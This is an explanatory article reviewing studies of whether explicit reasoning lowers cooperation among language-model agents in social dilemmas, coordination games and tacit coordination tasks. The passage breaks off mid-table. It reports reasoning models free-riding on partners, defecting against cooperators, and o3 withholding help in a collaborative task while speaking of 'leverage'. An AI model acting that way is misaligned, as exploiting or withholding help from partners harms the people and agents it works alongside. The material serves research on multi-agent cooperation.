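# When explicit reasoning helps language-model agents coordinate and reach better joint outcomes

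## What is the claim that reasoning makes language models selfish, and what would count against it?

Companies increasingly run large language models, which are programs that generate text, as agents that bargain, trade and divide work with people and other programs. Many of these models now use explicit reasoning, which is text a model writes before its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt asks the model to reason step by step. A reasoning model does so without being asked because its developers have trained it to reason at length first, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). Reasoning has made models much better at hard problems that one agent solves alone, but several 2025 studies report that it also makes models cooperate less and that groups of reasoning models earn less.

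### The experiments behind the claim

The evidence comes from social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting although all are better off if all cooperate. A game is any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player case. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other, who receives double. In each pair of payoffs, the row player's points come first.

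| | Other player gives | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gives | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| Keeps | 300, 0 | 100, 100 |

A player earns 100 points more by keeping than by giving, whatever the other player does. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own, is therefore for both players to keep. Each then ends up with 100 points, but would have had 200 if both had given. The public goods game poses the same conflict for a group. In Li and Shirado's version, four players have 100 points each, and whatever they contribute to a common pool is doubled and split equally among them. A player who contributes 100 points gets back 50 of the resulting 200, and so loses 50 while the group as a whole gains 100.

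Li and Shirado first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, play a single round of this game 100 times per condition. When it answered directly, it contributed in 96% of trials. The rate fell by roughly 60% when the prompt required five or six written steps, and was 33% with fifteen steps. Asking the model to review and revise its first answer cut cooperation by 57.7%. The prompt didn't tell GPT-4o to maximise its earnings. That aim appeared in the steps it wrote, and in one five-step trial the last step dealt with uncertainty and maximising its own return.

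They then compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five families in six games, again with 100 trials each. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has none. In the ultimatum game, it names the lowest offer it will accept, knowing that a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, so a higher threshold means it is more willing to punish a low offer. In third-party punishment, it watches one player take from another and can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. The table shows results for five of the games, without reasoning to the left of each arrow and with reasoning to the right.

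| Models | Prisoner's dilemma, % cooperating | Public goods, % cooperating | Dictator, % given | Ultimatum, lowest % accepted | Third-party, % punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 | 10 → 7 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 | 9 → 8 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 | 10 → 22 | 95 → 100 |
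| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 | 20 → 22 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B → extended thinking | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 50 → 10 | 28 → 21 | 100 → 59 |

Cooperation fell in every model family, but the results for punishment were mixed. In the sixth game, where the model can punish a partner who has just failed to return a gift, all five reasoning models punished less. But the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models accepted only higher offers in the ultimatum game and punished slightly more often as third parties.

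The drop in cooperation varies so much between models that an average would be misleading. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas even without reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, and Li and Shirado have to assume that the two share similar training data and foundations. The Claude and Qwen comparisons are cleaner because each turns thinking on and off in the same model, but their results differ sharply. With thinking on, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 100% to 0% for Qwen and from 100% to 96% for Claude.

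In a last experiment, Li and Shirado tested the effect on whole groups. They formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 in every proportion and ran 100 ten-round public goods games for each mix. Groups of only GPT-4o agents ended with 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 agents with 740. These figures are consistent with counting only gains above the starting endowments, which can total at most 4,000. Each added o1 agent lowered the total. In mixed groups, o1 agents tended to earn more than their GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds, by free-riding on their contributions. The partners then contributed less. In evenly mixed groups, cooperation began at 57.5% and settled below 50%, even though o1 became slightly more generous over the same period.

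Would it help if the players could enforce cooperation themselves? Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave them the means. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round an agent first joined one of two institutions and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's pool. An agent that contributes c tokens in an institution of N members earns

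(20 − c) + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions) / N.

Every agent had another 20 tokens per round. Members of the sanctioning institution could spend theirs on one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away. The other institution had no sanctions. Each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if all contribute everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

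| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Mean payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 |

The top four models are the non-reasoning ones, and each of them contributed more than any reasoning model. o1-mini was the clearest free-rider. It gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions and joined the sanctioning institution only 28% of the time. It explained one decision by writing that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The other reasoning models failed in different ways. At low and medium effort, o3-mini stayed near 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and high-effort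 o3-mini switched between giving and withholding.

Higher contributions did not reliably bring higher payoffs. GPT-4o-mini contributed far more than o1-preview or low-effort o3-mini and still earned less than either. Within o3-mini, each step up in reasoning effort (the setting that controls how much a model reasons) raised contributions and lowered payoffs. This can happen because a reward moves a token from one agent to another without changing the total, but a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the punished. Without punishment, an average contribution of 12.57 would have left each high-effort o3-mini agent with about 47.5 tokens. They averaged 36.95, less than if nobody had contributed. The results for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview come from single runs, because of the cost, so the ranking among the reasoning models is uncertain.

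Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues required every model, including the non-reasoning ones, to write out its reasoning before choosing. Llama-3.3-70B reasoned explicitly and still gave nearly everything. The study therefore compares two ways of training a model and cannot show how one model's behavior changes when it starts writing out its reasoning. Li and Shirado's test of GPT-4o can show this, but only for that model in a single game.

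### Games in which the players can fail without greed

Both studies used games that set each player's interest against the group's, but many situations are structured differently. In a coordination game, players do best by making matching or complementary choices. In one type, called the battle of the sexes, both players want to match, but each prefers a different match.

| | Other player picks A | Other player picks B |
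|---|---|---|
| Picks A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Picks B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In this coordination game, neither player gains by letting the other down, but they may still fail to match. Both matches are Nash equilibria, so the payoffs alone do not settle which to choose. In a stag hunt, another coordination game, one match is better than the other but riskier to try for. In the version used in *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), both players get 4 if both take the risk and 2 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) notes that cooperation yields the highest payoff, but only for agents that expect others to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find the better equilibrium.

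Bargaining can produce joint gains when the parties value things differently. Suppose Ana and Ben must share a workshop and a van. The workshop is worth 8 to Ana and 2 to Ben, the van is worth 2 to Ana and 8 to Ben, and half the use of either is worth half as much.

| Agreement | Ana | Ben | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each has half the use of both | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ana takes both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
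| Ana takes the workshop, Ben the van | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The individual payoff is what one party gets. The joint payoff, which *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) calls social welfare, is the sum over all parties. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could improve it for one party without making another worse off. The even split in the second row is not Pareto-efficient, because both parties prefer the last row. The last row is an integrative deal, which raises the joint payoff by giving each side what it values more than the other does. Ana taking both is Pareto-efficient, since anything Ben gains must come from her, but the joint payoff is only 10. Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, every outcome meets it except the one where both players keep, so even the outcome where one player gives everything and ends with 0 is Pareto-efficient.

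The joint payoff is also incomplete, because it counts only the players. Li and Shirado warn that cooperation among malicious actors can leave everyone else worse off, and two sellers who agree to keep prices high raise their joint payoff at their customers' expense.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Reasoning makes models selfish" can mean three things. The cooperation claim is that reasoning lowers the rate of cooperation in social dilemmas. The self-interest claim is that reasoning makes a model pursue its own payoff. The group claim is that reasoning harms groups by lowering their joint payoff. Single-round dilemmas can't distinguish between these claims, because a player that pursues its own payoff defects, and every defection lowers the joint payoff. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, each defection lowers it by 100 points.

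In a harmony game, each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. In the version in *When Numbers Start Talking*, two cooperators get 5 each; if only one player cooperates, it gets 2 and the defector gets 3; two defectors get 1 each. Two players that care only about their own payoffs will therefore cooperate and reach the maximum joint payoff of 10. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested models in a harmony game. The reasoning models cooperated 100% of the time under every condition, and the non-reasoning models did not. This result is consistent with the payoff argument, but it is limited evidence because each model was run only once per condition. A model that defects in every prisoner's dilemma, as the cooperation claim predicts, can still be the better partner in a game where self-interest and joint payoff favor the same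 choice. They often do in coordination and bargaining too. An agent that wants 3 or 2 points instead of 0 has to match its partner, and Ana gets her 8 by offering Ben the van.

The harmony game also reveals competitiveness, which is easy to mistake for self-interest. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) separates the two motives when it classifies the reasons that models write down. Self-interest is the pursuit of the highest personal payoff, while competitiveness is the desire to end up ahead of the other player. Both are reasons to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In the harmony game, a competitive player may still defect against a cooperator to get 3 against the cooperator's 2, even though cooperating would give each player 5.

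Reasoning may also do damage where incentives do not conflict. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a collaboration in which an agent loses nothing by helping. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 nevertheless withheld help, and across its runs it used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, although the environment had no market.

### What would count against each claim

The claim that reasoning reduces cooperation would fail if the same models, under the same prompts, cooperated as often with reasoning as without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close to this. The claim would also be weaker if models without reasoning defected just as much, and there is some evidence that they do. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models almost always defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. However, their prompts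 told every model to maximise its own points, and Li and Shirado's did not. Differences between models may also have causes other than reasoning. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), cooperation ranges from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company that made a model explains more of the variation than its reasoning capability does.

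Evidence against the self-interest claim is harder to find, because cooperation alone doesn't contradict it. A purely self-interested player cooperates in a harmony game, and may cooperate repeatedly with a partner who reciprocates. Better evidence would be a reasoning model knowingly giving up payoff when it can expect nothing in return. Li and Shirado's data contain some possible examples. A player that wanted only points would give nothing in the dictator game, yet o1 gave away 42% of its endowment on average and Claude with extended thinking gave 32%. Such a player would also accept any positive offer in the ultimatum game, but DeepSeek-R1 held out for 22%. Li and Shirado acknowledge that reasoning models do not defect unconditionally. The prompts did not rule out future interaction, so some of this generosity could be an attempt to gain more later. Even so, the data fit the claim that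 reasoning shifts the balance towards the model's own payoff much better than the claim that reasoning makes models purely selfish. Defection under an instruction to maximise points is poor evidence either way, since the model may just be following the prompt.

Testing the group claim requires comparing the joint payoffs of groups that reason with those of comparable groups that do not, in more kinds of game than the social dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) covers several kinds and finds no clear monotonic relationship between a model's general capability and the social welfare it achieves, though capability is only a rough stand-in for reasoning. Higher contributions are not enough to refute the claim, as o3-mini's falling payoffs show. A higher payoff for the agent that reasons is not enough either, because in the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who switches from giving to keeping gains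 100 points while its partner loses 200.

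## Does predicting the partner's move help a model take turns?

In a single round of the battle of the sexes, each player has to guess which option the other will pick. If they play repeatedly, they can take turns, so that each gets its preferred match in half the rounds. Human players often settle into this pattern. Taking turns requires some foresight, because a player has to pick the option it likes less in exactly those rounds when its partner is about to pick it.

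In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could take turns. The study first appeared in May 2023 and mainly covers GPT-4, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, so its results are out of date for current models. They are still useful because they compare the same model with and without one specific reasoning step.

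### A partner that alternates

In this version of the game, player 1 gets ten points and player 2 gets seven if both choose football. The points are reversed if both choose ballet, and neither player scores if their choices differ. Matching on either option therefore gives the pair 17 points. The prompts called the options J and F, listed the payoffs and the results so far, and stated that there would be ten rounds.

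Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4, as player 1, chose football in every round, so it matched its partner in only five of the ten rounds. The table compares this result with other ways the ten rounds could go.

| Pattern of play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 always picks football, player 2 alternates | 50 | 35 | 85 |
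| Both alternate in step | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| Both always pick football | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| Both alternate out of step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Self-interest cannot explain GPT-4's play. The program alternated regardless of what GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 could not gain by refusing to alternate. Alternating too would have earned GPT-4 35 more points and the program 50 more. In this game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the same moves would have raised both GPT-4's own score and the joint score.

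Two players who always pick football also reach a total of 170, but player 1 earns 30 points more than player 2. Once the players are choosing the same option every round, taking turns makes the split equal but does not raise the total.

A model that alternates between actions may not be taking turns, which can be judged only by comparing its moves with its partner's. When Akata and colleagues paired two copies of their courteous program, each copy opened with the other's preferred option, and the two chose different options in all ten rounds. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar behavior in language models that could not exchange messages. Across four games, 91.5% of agents running Qwen models and 83.2% of those running Granite models switched their action at every opportunity, even in the harmony game, where cooperating every time is best. In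 snowdrift, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so taking turns requires opposite moves. But 88.2% of the Qwen pairs that alternated perfectly made the same move at the same time.

GPT-4 had the opposite problem. Akata and colleagues checked that the wording wasn't the cause by changing the order and names of the options, replacing points with dollars or coins, and presenting the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. GPT-4 still matched the alternating program only half the time. When they gradually shifted the payoffs towards ballet, it went from always choosing one option to always choosing the other, and never alternated.

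Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had noticed the pattern by asking it, as a player, to predict the program's next move. Its predictions were right from round 5 onwards. When they showed it the same history as a game between two other players, its predictions were right from round 3. GPT-4 could predict what its partner would do, but its own choices didn't reflect those predictions.

### Predict first, then choose

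Akata and colleagues addressed this by having GPT-4 write down its prediction before choosing a move, a method they call social chain-of-thought. Each round, they give GPT-4 the rules and the history and ask it what the other player will do. GPT-4 then chooses its own move in light of its answer. Before round 6, for example, the program has played football, ballet, football, ballet, football. The prediction is ballet, and if that is right, GPT-4 gets 7 points for choosing ballet and 0 for choosing football. Without this step, GPT-4 had to give its choice as a single token (a word or part of a word), so it could not write anything about the partner first.

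With social chain-of-thought, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5, the same round in which its predictions had become reliable in the earlier test. It made the same choice as the program in eight of the ten rounds, up from five. The rates that Akata and colleagues report imply that GPT-4 earned 71 points and the program 65, for a joint payoff of 136, compared with 85 for stubborn play. Matching in the other two rounds would have raised the joint payoff to 170.

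The result depended on which player position GPT-4 had. The next table gives the number of matches in ten rounds, and multiplying that number by 17 gives the joint payoff.

| GPT-4's seat and partner | Choosing directly | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, with the alternating program | 5 | 8 |
| Player 2, with the alternating program | 5 | 3 |
| Player 1, with a program that always picks ballet | 6 | 9 |
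| Player 2, with a program that always picks football | 0 | 10 |
| Player 1, with a GPT-4 that chooses directly | 6 | 9 |
| Player 2, with a GPT-4 that chooses directly | 6 | 10 |

As player 2, GPT-4 matched the alternating program less often when it predicted the program's move first, and the joint payoff fell from 85 to 51. It failed to match in at least three of the last six rounds, although its predictions as player 1 were accurate by that stage. It may have been alternating out of step, but we can't tell from the match rate alone. Akata and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer each time. The figures appear to describe one ten-round game per pairing, so the claim that GPT-4 learned to alternate rests on a single game as player 1.

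The gains from prediction are larger and more consistent with partners that don't alternate. As player 2, GPT-4 without the prediction step never matched a program that always picked football, so both scored zero over ten rounds. With the step, GPT-4 accepted the less favorable outcome and matched every time, scoring 70 points to the program's 100.

The same happened when a GPT-4 that predicted first played one that chose directly. As player 2, the predicting copy chose football, its partner's preferred option, in all ten rounds and earned 70 points to the partner's 100. A player 2 that chose directly could have earned at most 60 points from the six rounds where the players' choices matched. Predicting therefore helped both players, but most of the gain went to the partner that had not predicted. Two copies that both predicted first also chose football in every round and split the points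 100 to 70, so neither pairing took turns.

A stubborn player can thus earn 100 points against one that predicts and adapts, compared with 85 from fair turn-taking. Holding out hurts the player against a program that ignores it, but helps against a partner that will yield. Predicting the next move helps a player avoid mismatches, but doesn't help it get a fairer share.

Akata and colleagues compared social chain-of-thought only with choosing directly. A general instruction to think step by step might have worked as well, so the comparison does not show that predicting the partner's move caused the improvement.

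### The test with human participants

People may be less predictable partners than programs or copies of GPT-4, so Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds of the battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. They told participants that the other player might be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4. One randomly assigned group played the version that chose directly in both games, and the other played the version that first predicted the participant's move. Participants earned a small bonus for each point.

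| Outcome | Effect of predicting first (β) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes: matches | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 |
| Battle of the sexes: participant's score | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: participant's score | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 |

The β values are regression estimates and can't be read as points or percentage points. A positive value means the outcome was higher with social chain-of-thought. An interval that includes zero, as in the last row, means the data do not show a difference.

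In the battle of the sexes, a match adds 17 points to the joint payoff and a mismatch adds none, so more matches mean a higher joint payoff. The participants scored higher, so they got part of that gain. This is better evidence than the games with the alternating program, because it comes from many people who were free to respond to GPT-4 as they liked.

The prisoner's dilemma results are harder to interpret. Two cooperators got 8 points each, two defectors got 5 each, and a lone defector got 10 while its partner got 0. The joint payoff was therefore 16 if both cooperated and 10 otherwise, so more mutual cooperation again means a higher total. But the participants' own scores did not measurably rise. Either GPT-4 received most of the extra points, or the participants' share was too small to detect.

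GPT-4 had much more room to improve in this game than its good scores suggest. When a program defected in the first round and then cooperated for the remaining nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. It earned 90 points, nothing in the first round and 10 in each later one, and the program earned 10. Had both cooperated from round 2, the pair would have earned 154 instead of 100. Telling GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes led it to cooperate again. Telling it precisely that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate led it to defect throughout. An accurate forecast of the partner therefore has opposite effects in the two games if the player cares only about its own score: it helps the player to match in the battle of the sexes and to exploit a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. (How models behave when they don't know which round is the last is a matter for the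 section on repeated cooperation.)

Participants were also more likely to think the version that predicted first was a person. Akata and colleagues give an estimate of 0.54 for this, but their interval of 0.05 to 0.42 does not contain it, so at least one of the figures must be a misprint.

### Reasoning that disturbs a settled convention

More recent work on the same game suggests the opposite. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models each play 50 rounds against a copy of itself. The models were Llama-3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 32B and 72B. If both players chose Opera, player A got 2 points and player B got 1. If both chose Football, the points were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither got any. The models either answered with one word, reasoned step by step before answering, or could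 reason privately first ("scratchpad mode"). In all three conditions, the prompt included instructions to maximise their own total payoff and to think about the opponent's likely strategy.

When they answered directly, three of the four models settled on Opera in essentially every round. A pair that always does so earns 150 points, 100 for player A and 50 for player B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos observed that when the models reasoned, player B began choosing Football, its preferred option, and the players coordinated less.

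Their measure is the Nash distance. If a and b are the shares of rounds in which A and B choose Opera, the distance from an equilibrium with shares a* and b* is

√2 × √((a − a*)² + (b − b*)²),

and the Nash distance is the smallest such value over all equilibria. The game has three: both always choose Opera, both always choose Football, or each randomises, with A choosing Opera two thirds of the time and B one third. The table gives the average distance, with the standard deviation across 10 runs (15 for the smallest model).

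| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.30 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Step by step | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.14 ± 0.13 | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Scratchpad | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.17 |

If player A always chose Opera and player B switched to Football in about 28% of rounds, the distance would be roughly the 0.39 that Llama 8B reached with step-by-step reasoning, and the pair would earn about 108 points instead of 150. This is only one possibility, because many patterns of play produce the same distance. For example, perfect turn-taking earns 150 points and mismatching in all 50 rounds earns 0, but both have a distance of 0.333. Even at a distance of zero, players can often fail to match. If they randomise independently in the equilibrium proportions, they match in only four rounds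 out of nine on average. The distances therefore don't show how many points the models lost by reasoning, and the claim that coordination fell depends on Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's description of the play.

Qwen 32B moved in the opposite direction, from 0.30 to 0.03. Its direct play was already poor. In a run without randomness in its answers, it alternated exactly out of phase with its copy and failed to coordinate in all 50 rounds. The paper describes its direct play in the table's runs as partly anti-coordinating in one place and coordinated in another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. However, Qwen 32B was the only one of the four models with no settled convention to lose.

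The circuit in the paper's title concerns a different game, a prisoner's dilemma with the actions named Cooperate and Defect. The three larger models cooperated in every round when they answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 70B almost always defected, which lowered the joint payoff over 50 rounds from 300 points to about 100. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then estimated which action the models favored at successive layers. In the 8B model, the early and middle layers favored defecting, then the probability of cooperating rose to 0.95 near the end and fell to 0.39 at the last layer. They call the late rise a cooperative override. They could move the model's choice from certain defection to near-certain cooperation by adjusting its internal activity along one direction.

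Much of this depends on what the actions are called. When they were renamed Circle and Square, the steady cooperation gave way to mixed play and the late rise disappeared, so the direct answers are weak evidence of any concern for the partner. The link to reasoning is also weaker than the paper claims. The paper reports that the size of the last correction ranks the models by their behavior with step-by-step reasoning, but that ranking treats Llama 70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, and zero on the paper's scale means that both players defect. The same intervention gave no graded control over choices in the battle of the sexes, so the override does not explain the results there.

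### How both results can hold

How well the models coordinated before predicting their partner's moves explains much of the difference in results. Without prediction, GPT-4 missed at least four rounds out of ten in every pairing in the table of matches above, so it had room to improve. Three of the models in the later study already matched in nearly every round. Their joint payoff could not exceed 150, and it would fall if one model changed its behavior and its partner did not follow. Qwen 32B fits this explanation because it started badly and got closer to equilibrium.

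Player B also has a reason to challenge the existing convention if it thinks A might give way, because it gets 1 point per round from Opera and would get 2 from Football. Over 50 rounds, B gains by holding out for Football if A gives way for good after fewer than 25 missed rounds, since 2 points in each remaining round then add up to more than the 50 points B would get from Opera. In Akata and colleagues' game, the gain from switching is proportionally smaller and the game is shorter, so player 1 would have to give way after fewer than three missed rounds for player 2 to beat the 70 points it gets by accepting football throughout. A self-interested player that thinks ahead therefore has much more reason to challenge the convention in the later study. The pair loses 3 points in every missed round whether or not B succeeds, and success only moves one point per round from A to B.

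The instructions also differ. Under social chain-of-thought, the model predicts the other player's next move, and the best reply to any firm prediction is to match it. "Think step by step about what to do" lets the model consider which match it would like and how to get it. Two copies of GPT-4 that predicted each other's moves both chose football in all ten rounds, although player 2 would have preferred ballet. This is the closest parallel to the later study, and reasoning by both players did no harm. However, the later prompts also mentioned the opponent's likely strategy, so the instructions differ less than they seem to.

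Another reason for caution about the explanation that player B asserts itself is that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models also moved away from equilibrium in the stag hunt, where both players prefer the same match. Step-by-step reasoning raised the distance from equilibrium from 0.00 to 0.29 for Llama 8B and from 0.00 to 0.21 for Qwen 72B, with large differences between runs. A conflict over whose preferred match to play cannot explain this. Part of the loss may come from reasoning making choices more variable, which is harmful whenever two players need to keep doing the same thing.

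The option that players settle on may have little to do with either player's preference. In 11 of 12 pairings of different models that answered directly, the players settled mostly or entirely on Opera, whichever model was in seat A. Opera was also listed first, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models chose it for that reason. In Akata and colleagues' published example, Football comes first in both players' prompts, so the order may also have led the two copies of GPT-4 to agree on it.

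## Does more reasoning help agents settle on the same choice without talking?

Predicting a partner's next move, as GPT-4 did with social chain-of-thought, is easiest when the prediction can be based on the partner's earlier moves. Players who choose only once, without exchanging messages, have no earlier moves to use. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match, which happens in 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs.

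As in the battle of the sexes, every match is a Nash equilibrium, so equilibrium theory gives no reason to prefer one to another. Reasoning further about the payoffs is circular, because each player's best answer is whatever the other says. Two players who choose at random match once in 100 attempts on average.

People do better than that. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* notes that they often converge on 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. A focal point stands out for reasons unrelated to its payoff, so players who cannot talk expect each other to choose it. A number may stand out because it is the smallest, the largest or the one in the middle, or because it means something in the players' culture.

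Ido Aharon and colleagues describe this with a salience function S, which gives each equilibrium e a number S(e) for how strongly it stands out to a player. The focal point is the equilibrium with the highest value. If both players have the same function with a single highest value, they choose the same equilibrium. If A stands out most to one player and B to the other, they choose differently, however carefully each thinks. Reasoning can help a player find an option that is unique in some way, but it can't make the partner's salience function the same as its own.

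### The same questions for people and models

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions. The human answers come from experiments that Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010. Those experiments had around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. The options for one Nottingham question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

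Each question came with one of three instructions. Under "pick", players choose an option, and their earnings don't depend on anyone else. Under "guess", they try to name the option a partner has chosen. Under "coordinate", both players earn points if they choose the same option and nothing otherwise. The basic prompts for "guess" and "coordinate" told the model that its partner was another language model.

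The coordination index (CI) is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group have chosen the same option. If n players choose among m options, and m_j of them choose option j, then

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose ten players face five options, and 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 of them choose each one. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 32/90, or about 0.36. The normalised coordination index (NCI) multiplies this by the number of options, which gives 1.78. Random choice produces an NCI of about 1 on average, and complete agreement among five options produces 5.

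The table gives average NCI scores with the basic prompt. The Llama column pools three 70-billion-parameter models, and the Qwen column pools two 72-billion-parameter models.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
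| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People who are asked only to pick an answer follow their own tastes and match little more often than chance, but their scores rise sharply when they need to match. The models start high and rise much less. Most of their agreement seems to come from giving similar answers anyway, rather than from thinking about what a partner would choose. In one question, the prizes were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing. People's NCI rose from 1.46 under "pick" to 4.33 under "coordinate", when most chose money. The models' NCI fell from 2.80 to 2.71.

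Models from different families agree less. When Aharon and colleagues pooled Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models, people clearly outperformed them in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". Mixing people with models also lowered agreement. A mixed group of people and GPT-oss-120B scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham under "coordinate".

### Longer rationales, arbitrary rules

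Aharon and colleagues tested the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-oss, whose reasoning effort can be set to low, medium or high. This let them compare each model with itself at different settings. They found no clear evidence that higher effort raised the NCI, and in some cases higher effort lowered it. The larger model's rationales grew more elaborate, but they often ended in a rule such as taking the first option on the list.

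That rule failed partly because Aharon and colleagues presented each question in three random orders, with 30 runs per order, and the prompt didn't mention that a partner might see a different order. The first option is a reasonable focal point if both players see the same list, but the reasoning was weak because it assumed this without checking. If the three orders begin with different options, a model that always picks the first one spreads its 90 answers evenly over three options and gets an NCI of only about 1.6.

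More reasoning can also produce too many candidates. One Nottingham question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who had to guess a partner's choice mostly said 2000. Many models said 1979, because it is the only prime number in the list. With a prompt about Nottingham culture, GPT-oss-120B at high effort often said 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league. Each of these years is unique in some respect, but a reason for choosing 1979 is useful only if the partner finds the same reason and also stops looking for others.

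Models can agree with each other and still choose differently from people. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people who had to match mostly chose Florida. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models turned to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models' NCI under "guess" reached 4.75, compared with 2.77 for people, but a model paired with a person would still usually have failed to match.

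A prompt telling the model that it was paired with a person from Nottingham, and should choose what someone from there would choose, worked better than extra effort. On the question about times of the week, the models then chose Saturday night almost every time, as most people had, and their NCI under "coordinate" was 4.74. The prompt gave all the models the same standard for judging what stands out, so the gain doesn't show that they had become better at finding one themselves.

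### Dividing discs without talking

In those questions, every match was worth the same to both players. The Bargaining Table, the other game in which Aharon and colleagues varied reasoning effort, adds a conflict of interest. Two players have fixed positions on a 9 × 9 board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player it is assigned to gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of that value. For a disc worth 3, agreeing adds 3 to the joint payoff and disagreeing subtracts 1.2. Assigning each disc to the nearer player is an obvious focal point.

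The model was paired with human choices from an earlier experiment, so nobody could respond to it. The table gives mean payoffs, averaged over the two sizes of GPT-oss. Each joint payoff is the sum of the two columns before it.

| Instruction | Reasoning effort | Human | GPT-oss | Joint payoff |
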